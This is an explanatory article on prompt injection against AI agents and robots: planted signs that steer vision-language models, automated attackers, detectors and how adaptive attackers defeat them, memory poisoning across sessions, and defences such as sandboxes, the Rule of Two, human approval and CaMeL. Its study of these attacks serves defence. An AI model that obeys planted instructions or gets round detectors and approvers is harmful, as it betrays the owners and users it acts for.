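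Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university building. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. When GPT-4o controlled the car, it chose to go forward in 87.8% of tests with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL2.5 made this mistake less often with a sign, in 54.3% and 42.1% of tests respectively, but more often without one, in 17.4%.

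In one of these tests, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the danger of a collision but still told the car to proceed because of the sign. The evidence for stopping and the instruction to go were in the same image.

The camera was already there. The weakness came from software that reads the text in an image as language and may act on it, which increased the exposure without changing the attack surface. An older detector might fail to recognise an altered sign, but it would not follow instructions written on a poster.

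Checking the camera against other sensors would not directly expose such an attack, because the camera's reading is accurate. The sign is real, and LiDAR would confirm that a flat object is there. Other sensors could still help by detecting the obstacle that the sign tells the car to ignore. They would be less useful in the tracking test, because the drone had to decide whether a car belonged to the police, which radar cannot determine.

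These test systems were simpler than deployed driverless cars. An off-the-shelf model issued commands based on camera frames, apparently with nothing else to overrule it. In the standard driverless design that Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe, a sign would also have to get past the car's other sensors, its map and its separate planning stage. The attackers in the study also knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. The results therefore don't show that a sign could steer a commercial robotaxi. They are more relevant to cheaper robots and drones, and to future cars if developers let a vision-language model make driving decisions.

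Making such a robot ignore all text would remove the weakness but also much of the model's usefulness. Burbano and colleagues point out in their 2026 conference slides on *CHAI* that agents need to read stop signs, and that it is hard to tell which signs are legitimate because some of them move. Accepting instructions only from approved people could work in a household but not on a public street, where a road worker the car has never encountered may need to redirect it. The researchers conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, which is much harder than filtering text.

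### Vehicles and text agents compared

Combining inputs is only one of the differences between a vehicle that measures its surroundings and an agent that reads.

| | Vehicles | Text agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's distance | Usually near the vehicle or its route | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Cost of repeating an attack | Often new equipment, travel or preparation for each place | Close to nothing, and one text can reach many agents |
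| Independent checks | Several sensors on the same scene, if the software compares them | Almost none for instructions; some for widely reported facts |
| Time to respond | Often a second or two | No physical deadline, though an unsupervised agent may act in seconds |
| Safe fallback | Slow down or stop, which can itself be dangerous | Do nothing and ask, unless the action has already happened |

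How much a success rate matters depends on how easily the attack can be repeated. If planted text works on 1% of web-reading agents and reaches 1,000 of them, the attacker can expect ten victims. A roadside attack on cars that works 50% of the time would take twenty attempts to reach the same number, each with some risk of the attacker being seen. Comparing only the two percentages would make the cars look fifty times as vulnerable.

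Signs narrow this gap. In the *CHAI* tests, signs worked almost as well on new images as on those Burbano and colleagues had used to design them. On the new images, they changed GPT-4o's decision in 71% of landing tests, 91% of tracking tests and 82% of driving tests. A printed sign could therefore affect every passing robot with a similar model, without anyone standing beside it. The attacker would still have to put the sign up, and people could see it and take it down.

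Text agents have the advantage in the last two rows of the table. An assistant that finds two conflicting bank account numbers for a supplier can leave the invoice unpaid until someone phones the supplier, and the delay will rarely do much harm. A car that gets conflicting reports about an obstacle just ahead may have barely a second to react. If it brakes to be safe, the vehicle behind may hit it, and an attacker who only wanted it to stop has succeeded.

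## Training models to resist injected instructions, and detecting them

An assistant can hold back a suspicious invoice and ask its owner about it only if something flags it. Developers have three main ways to make that more likely: training the model to put its user's instructions above text it reads, marking text that came from outside, and running separate detectors. These methods don't change what the agent reads or may do, so they leave the attack surface as it was and aim to reduce exposure. On the newest models, they work very well against known attacks but much less reliably against attackers who keep adjusting their methods.

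### Ranking instructions by their source

A model can be trained to prioritise text according to whether it is labelled as a developer's instructions, a user's request or a tool result. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as getting models to reliably prioritise the most trusted source, where sources can include safety policies, developers, users and information found online.

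The training examples contain conflicting instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a request to send an email. Training rewards the model for following the user and ignoring the page's request. The trained model still takes in the same text and produces the same kinds of tool calls, but fewer of those calls serve an attacker. After OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, its average score on 16 tests of this skill rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

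A model trained to resist injected instructions can still obey those on a page it reads. It can also ignore text it should have followed, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as a colleague's to-do list. The model's ranking of its sources also depends on correct labels. OpenClaw's group messages were mislabelled, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have obeyed strangers.

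The training also needs a supply of good attacks, which people write slowly, so OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios replicated from the public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered a new class of direct attack, in which the attacker addresses the model instead of planting text for it to find. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this class worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI already knew about this attack, and known attacks are the easiest to train against.

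### Marking untrusted text

Marking requires no training. The agent's software changes outside text before the model reads it, so that the model can tell where the text came from. Spotlighting, a method Hines and colleagues published in 2024, visibly changes the form of a tool result but keeps its content, for example by putting a special character between the words. Simpler methods put a warning in the prompt or repeat the user's request after the tool result (the "sandwich" method). A related method, paraphrasing, rewrites the outside text to break up an attacker's carefully chosen wording, but it may also garble something that has to stay exact, such as an account number.

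Zhu and colleagues tested all four methods on their nine small open models, along with a keyword filter and a second language model acting as a judge. Nearly all of these defences failed. With the sandwich method, the hijack rate for the most resistant model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 82% by about one percentage point, or roughly six of 576 cases. The increase could be chance, but the method clearly didn't help. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some defences distract the model.

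A mark shows where text came from, but the model still has to use that information. These small models had very little resistance of their own, so marking may do more for a model trained on what the marks mean.

### Detectors

A detector scores or flags a piece of text, such as a tool result. The surrounding software can then remove the text, warn the model or stop the run. A keyword filter misses anything an attacker rewords. A language model acting as judge can recognise rewordings, but it also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool both the judge and the agent.

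Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes detectors at two points. In many of Anthropic's products, "probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that inspects the model's proposed actions and blocks potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. The benefit is smaller if one attack can fool both, for instance with a plausible pretext that gets past the probes and also makes the resulting action look like part of the task.

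Other detectors look inside the model. Zhu and colleagues found that hijacked models were less certain about their next words than models in normal runs. They built a detector that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, when it is about to use a tool, and uses them to decide whether to block the action. The detector was highly accurate on several models. But customers who rent a closed model can't see its hidden states, so only the developer could add such a detector.

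Detectors for injected instructions also flag some harmless inputs, and making them less sensitive lets more attacks through. If a detector flags 1% of harmless messages, an assistant that stops at every flag will stop about four times while reading 400 harmless messages overnight.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn against directly comparing results for defences at different layers. For example, a detector's score counts all the hostile texts it flagged, including some that would never have fooled the model.

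### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model. The defences included prompting methods, specially trained models and detectors. Most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, which generally used fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks against each defence and refined them based on its responses, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

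A test with fixed attacks shows whether a defence stops known attacks, and the developer may have adjusted the defence until it stopped them. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for other attacks.

Adaptive tests may give the attacker too much help. Anthropic says this about its own tests, in which the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Later results partly support this. The adaptive search by Hofer and colleagues rarely beat GPT-5 in a single attempt, and attacks they optimised on small open models did not work on it. An attacker therefore has to practise on the target model itself. This may not be much of an obstacle for a commercial agent, since anyone can open an account and practise on their own copy without the intended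 victim seeing the failed attempts.

Developers have also responded by using adaptive attackers themselves. OpenAI trains against GPT-Red, and Anthropic cites the work by Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. The system card for Fable 5.1 includes both fixed and adaptive tests, and their results differ greatly.

### How well current models resist

Anthropic published the following results in September 2026. The security firm Gray Swan ran the first test and supplied the attacker for the next two. All four tested the public version of Fable 5.1.

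| Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success without injection detectors | Success with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public competitions | Up to 15 | No | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | It had trained on these scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes | 0.07% | 0.07% |
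| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No, the attacks were made against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The 1,804 competition attacks had all worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1 did especially well on the coding scenarios in this set, where attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But when Gray Swan ran its newest trained attacker on a different set of coding scenarios, more than half of all single attempts succeeded.

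In the coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with other classifiers that look for misuse such as hacking and pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in the test went to Opus 4.8, and the figures imply that attacks on it succeeded nearly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The safeguard against misuse had therefore made the agent more exposed to injected instructions, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

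The same fallback did far better against the competition attacks, where only 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 ended in a successful attack. The two tests used different scenarios, but the trained attacker probably accounts for most of the jump from 0.06% to almost 90%.

None of the 2,826 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, which is encouraging, but this result may overstate the model's resistance. The classifiers had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker. The attacker had also learned on earlier Claude models and might do better after practising on Fable 5.1. Even without these problems, zero successes in that many attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.1%.

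In the coding test, Anthropic's probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, attackers still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. A detector like this is therefore much better at stopping an attacker who gets one chance than one who can keep trying.

The screen-operation results are better evidence of resistance, because the attacker could optimise against the test cases and still succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts. In the browsing test, auto mode stopped every attack, but the attacks were written for an older model. Anthropic has since released a newer version, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

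OpenAI's figures follow a similar pattern, with planted text harder to resist than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on average. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's work in training the model, so a different attacker might do better with direct attacks.

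Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is about a quarter lower than the August rate, if OpenAI used the same test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, another model in the family, describes it as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

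Evidence on Google's Gemini 4 family comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has worked on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model resists the attacks in other benchmarks very well, but it is not immune.

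### Whether more capable models are harder to hijack

Newer models are generally harder to hijack when they operate a screen. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With the same number of attempts on Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%). The attacks may have changed between the two tests, but they probably didn't get weaker.

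In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker had succeeded against the newer Opus 5 at least once in each of its 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic's models seem unlikely to have become that much worse in seven months, so the perfect score in February was probably due largely to a weaker attacker.

Greater capability doesn't reliably help either. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, but attacks on it succeeded less often in coding (19.47% against the strongest attacker) and in browsing (0.28%). Part of the reason is that none of Sonnet 5's coding requests went to an older model. On screen tasks, attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (2.25%) than against Fable 5.1 (0.07%). This fits the earlier finding from the public competition that scores on a difficult science test barely predicted resistance. How a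 developer trains a model against injection seems to matter more than the model's capability.

Models often resist injected instructions better when they reason before acting. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 3.57% to 0.18% on screen tasks and halved the rate against Sonnet 5 in coding. But attacks on Opus 5 in coding worked slightly more often with reasoning.

A model's score can also change without any change to the model. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the competition benchmark. In the September system card, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, and the new figure also included requests that fell back to older models.

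Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Small chances over long runs

Even a very low success rate can matter to an agent that runs for a long time. Suppose each hostile item that an agent reads has a 0.1% chance of hijacking it, which was the rate for Fable 5.1 on a single competition attack. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in n hostile items is:

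1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives 9.5% after 100 hostile items and 63% after 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, the chance would pass 50% after only 24 items.

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so 1,000 hostile items could take a long time to arrive. If an agent read 1,000 items a day and one of them was hostile, the 0.1% attack success rate would give it about a 31% chance of being hijacked within a year. An owner who doesn't know how many hostile items the agent meets can't use a developer's attack success rate to forecast the chance of a hijacking.

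The attempts are often not independent, because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in one task out of ten and never in the other nine, so the average is still 0.1%. If an agent spends its whole run on one randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one success after 1,000 hostile items is about 10%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent, because nine times out of ten the agent is on a task where no attack works. Repeating nearly the same text has a similar effect.

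Published tests show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the model worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would rise to 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 against an earlier version of the coding attacker are further from what independence would predict. About 0.3% of attempts succeeded. With 200 independent attempts per scenario, the attacker should have succeeded in roughly 18 of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in seven.

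This offers limited reassurance about agents that work for months. In these tests the attacker keeps trying in the same scenario, but a long-running agent moves from one task to another and is more likely to reach a vulnerable one eventually. In the example above, the figure would return to 63% if the agent drew a new task at random for every hostile item.

Attackers who adapt raise the chance of success further. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and they learn enough from each failure to add 0.1 percentage points to the next, so that the hundredth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then over 99%, compared with 9.5% if every attempt has a 0.1% chance. Few attackers could improve this steadily against a stranger's agent, because they may never find out why an attempt failed, but they can learn much of what they need beforehand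 by practising on an agent in their own account.

For a company with many customers, whether attacks succeed independently of each other affects the timing of successful attacks but not their average number. If a million agents each read one hostile item a day and the average success rate is 0.1%, the company should expect about 1,000 hijacked agents a day. If the attackers all use different texts, the daily number will stay close to that. If they share one text, there may be almost no hijacked agents for weeks, then a very large number on the day somebody finds a wording that works.

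## Limiting an agent's powers and requiring human approval

If somebody finds a wording that hijacks thousands of agents in a day, the damage depends on what those agents can access and do. Their owners can limit this in advance or require a person to approve the agents' actions. Limits can hold even when the model is completely fooled, though most make the agent less useful. Human approval is a much weaker check than it sounds, at least as most products have used it.

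### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An assistant that schedules meetings has to read and change the calendar, but it doesn't need to see its owner's tax records or delete email. If it has access only to the calendar, an attacker who hijacks it can disrupt the calendar but nothing else.

A sandbox applies the same principle to everything around the agent. The operating system, or a simulated computer in which the agent runs, blocks access to files outside certain folders or to servers that aren't on an approved list. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls deterministic because they follow fixed rules outside the model that planted text can't override, whereas training and detectors only make an attack less likely to succeed.

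Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A hijacked coding agent could send out its owner's login keys over an open network, and if only the network were restricted, it could use its file access to break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

Sandboxes also have gaps. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent sends to the operating system, but the agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic warns that an agent in any sandbox with network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still alter its code. If the owner later runs that code outside the sandbox, the sandbox can't contain the damage.

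### The lethal trifecta

Least privilege doesn't show which powers are dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, the ability to read text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant instructions in the text telling the agent to send out the private data. Without any one of the three powers, the theft fails even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

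An email tool that can send replies provides all three by itself. Other ways for data to leave are easy to miss. Willison points out that a tool that loads an image, or just shows the user a link to click, can send information to whoever runs the server.

He considers external communication the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent far less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because it doesn't rely on another AI model that an attacker could also fool. Even in this mode, planted text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode reduces functionality somewhat and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison inferred from its existence that the default settings don't robustly protect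 against a determined data thief.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A hijacked agent could do harm without sending anything out, for example by deleting a company's records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore extends the trifecta to three broader properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to "sensitive systems or private data", and being able to "change state or communicate externally". The rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. A new session begins when the agent restarts without any of the earlier text in its context.

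The rule is named after a guideline for Google's Chromium browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the guideline, which dates from 2019, is that programmers should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta works through four hypothetical agents, with three possible designs for the first.

| Agent | What it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
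| Email-Bot, first design | Untrusted input | It reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends |
| Email-Bot, second design | Sensitive access | It works in a test environment with no sensitive data |
| Email-Bot, third design | Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |
| Travel assistant | Free action and communication | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it has made up itself |
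| Web research assistant | Sensitive access | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted input | Software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it |

The coding agent can change a company's live systems, and Meta designed the example to need few human interventions. It has more power and less supervision than the travel assistant, but a stranger would struggle to get any text to it. A dishonest employee, or an outsider using an employee's account, could still do so.

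The travel assistant keeps all three abilities, since it reads the web, holds private details and makes bookings. It satisfies the rule only because a person confirms what it does, so its safety depends heavily on how carefully that person checks. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

An owner can also change an agent's combination of powers during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Text from the web may have hijacked the agent by then, so the block on communication has to be complete. The agent must also be unable to damage the internal systems, since it could delete a database without an outside connection.

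Meta's rule limits how many kinds of ability an agent has, but not how many inputs it reads. The research assistant can therefore go from reading one web page to reading a thousand without breaking the rule. Each new site widens its attack surface, but none gives an attacker access to private data, because the sandbox keeps that data out.

### Willison's objection

Willison liked the rule because it covered more than data theft. But in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected to a diagram in which Meta labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". He argued that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

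Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive access" includes any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without such access may change things freely, but only where little is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. The wording of the three properties and the limit of two is the same as when Willison first quoted them.

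Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but an owner still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and that requires working out what an attacker could do with each one. For example, an agent might answer questions on a company's public forum without access to any private data. An attacker who hijacked it could post links to a scam under the company's name. If the forum counts as sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, the agent complies with the rule but can still hurt customers.

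Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Those results may not always be minor. An agent that can only read and report could give its owner a false figure from a planted document, and the owner might base a large investment on it.

### What one session leaves for the next

Suppose a research agent with no access to private data reads web pages and saves its notes in a file. Later, a new session opens the notes, reads the owner's accounts and emails a report. If the owner treats the notes as trustworthy because the agent wrote them, each session counts as having only two of the three properties. But the two sessions together have all three, and the notes may contain an instruction from a web page.

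Meta's post doesn't discuss memory or specify whether saving a note counts as changing state. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the material an agent stores in one session influences its behaviour in the next. In the first session, the agent encountered an unauthorised rule in outside content, such as an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The researchers then removed that content and started a new session with an ordinary task, keeping only what the agent had stored. They ran 192 such cases three times each on OpenClaw and Claude Code, with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model.

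When the agent had retained the rule, it followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In more than half of the later sessions, it made the choice the attacker wanted but still completed the task and otherwise behaved normally, so its user would have had little reason to look closer. With the same model, OpenClaw followed the rule 12 to 17 percentage points more often than Claude Code. The difference between the two models was much smaller.

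These figures leave out every case in which the agent didn't save the rule. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made it more likely to save one. Still, in a separate test of Claude Code with GPT-5, the share of agents following a stored rule fell only from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions.

A model may also detect a planted rule without deleting it. In one test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 detected an instruction to always recommend a particular credit card, refused to follow it and warned the user. It left it to the user to delete the rule, so the rule was still there for later sessions.

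The obvious fix is to treat stored text as untrusted whenever the session that wrote it had read anything untrusted. The afternoon session would then have to give up the accounts, the email or the notes. Nearly all the memory of an assistant that reads the web every day would soon count as untrusted, which is a serious drawback for a product that people buy partly because it remembers things.

### How well people catch harmful requests

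Many of these designs fall back on asking a person for approval. Whether that person stops an attack depends on what the request shows, what they can judge from it, and how often they have to answer such requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's products require far too much of approvers. To judge one step, a person has to understand the task like an expert, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The more the agent does, the less practice its user gets at the work they are supposed to check, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial automation in 1983.

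Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people paying less attention to what they approve because they click "approve" so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they do object when there is something worth reading.

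Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the automated check on proposed actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

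The testers added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. That is less than half their overall catch rate, perhaps because commands that were hard for the software to judge were also hard for people.

The experiment has weaknesses as a measure of real vigilance. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run and wants more independent evidence. Anthropic's results for injected instructions are weaker evidence for auto mode than they seem. With auto mode on, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed, but the average success rate without it was already only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160.

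People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

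Fatigue explains only part of the difference between the two experiments, because Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even at the start. A likelier reason is what people saw and what else they were doing. Yan's participants had only to supervise, and they read plain descriptions that included the recipient, the data or the amount of money, whereas a technical command interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were coding. The experiments also defined failure differently. Some of Yan's seven actions were hardly harmful, and most people readily let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

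Asking users for approval less often did not help by itself. Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They then answered about 11 requests instead of 18 but blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the worst actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable.

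Neither experiment included an attacker who worded requests to look harmless, but the catch rates still give a sense of how much approval helps. The invented figures for the email assistant earlier assumed that approval halves the damage. A catch rate of 59.6% would remove slightly more than half of the damage, while a rate of 13.6% would remove only about a seventh. An attacker who gets several chances is more likely to succeed. If a person catches 59.6% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, the chance of catching all of five requests is under 8%, although someone who spots the first may well switch the agent off.

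### When the approver is the one deceived

Removing human approval removes whatever checking the person did, but it can also remove a target for attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them innocent-looking summaries of harmful actions. In such an attack, the agent may be unable to do the damage alone, so the attacker needs the person's approval.

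People can also usually do more than the agent can. In another test in *Bad Memory*, an agent told its user to install vulnerable software instead of installing it itself. Sandboxing the agent doesn't protect a user who follows that advice on an ordinary computer.

An assistant that pays invoices could be allowed to pay only the bank accounts on a fixed list, which nobody can add to through the assistant, or to pay any account once an employee clicks "approve". With the fixed list, the assistant works without human approval, but no email can make it pay a new account. With approval, a fake notice that a supplier has changed banks could deceive the employee as well as the model. The fixed list is therefore probably safer against this fraud, though it would not stop the assistant from paying a false invoice to a listed supplier.

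Removing the human approver helps only if a firm limit on what the assistant can do replaces them. If the assistant could pay any account without approval, an attacker would have one fewer obstacle, and wording that deceived the assistant at one company could work at every company using the same product. An employee who phones the supplier is a real check because the attacker doesn't control the call.

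### What each limit costs

These measures reduce different components of autonomy, and some cost much less than others.

| Measure | What the agent loses | When the loss is small |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Powers | The task never needed the access |
| Sandbox | Powers over files and the network | The agent can work on a copy, as in much programming |
| Trusted sources only | Inputs | The material comes from inside one organisation |
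| No outgoing communication | Powers | The user wants an answer, not an action |
| New session without stored memory | Run length | Each task stands alone |
| Approval of actions | Freedom from human approval | Risky actions are rare and easy to describe |

The email assistant's owner might not notice if it could no longer delete messages, but an assistant meant to answer new customers can't do its job if it is limited to known senders. Permissions that change with the task can reduce this loss of usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting access when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, but admits that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

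Approval takes the least effort when owners reserve it for a few actions they could not undo. Even with auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Approving a plan takes less effort than approving every command, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. However, text the agent reads later may make it deviate from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced programmers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

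Some of the agents people most want don't fit any of these compromises well. Meta gives the example of a background process, where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI agents might eventually supervise instead, but a supervisor that reads the same planted text could also be fooled by it.

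## Keeping untrusted data away from an agent's decisions

Planted text cannot mislead a model that never reads it. Several designs therefore divide an agent's work between two models. One, the planner, chooses the actions but sees only what the user wrote. The other reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them without showing the planner the contents, so reading more emails doesn't make the planner easier to hijack. But many useful tasks require the planner to choose actions based on what the emails say.

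### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division. He called the planner the privileged model, the reader the quarantined model, and the software between them the controller. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it in a variable, a named container such as VAR1.
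2. The controller fetches the email but tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. It can also return a bad summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller has checked it against a fixed list of labels, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", because such an answer cannot contain an instruction.

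Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

### CaMeL and the wrong address

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attack that this design does not stop. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But an attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document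 to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to prevent this. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program, and a custom interpreter runs it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In the example, the tag shows that Bob's address came from the notes. A policy for sending email can therefore reject the address unless the user already knows it, or have the software ask the user first.

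*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, travel service and chat workspace. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Willison welcomed CaMeL, and later Lockdown Mode, for not relying on more AI. But CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users still have to answer the questions the policies leave open.

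### Labels and two policies

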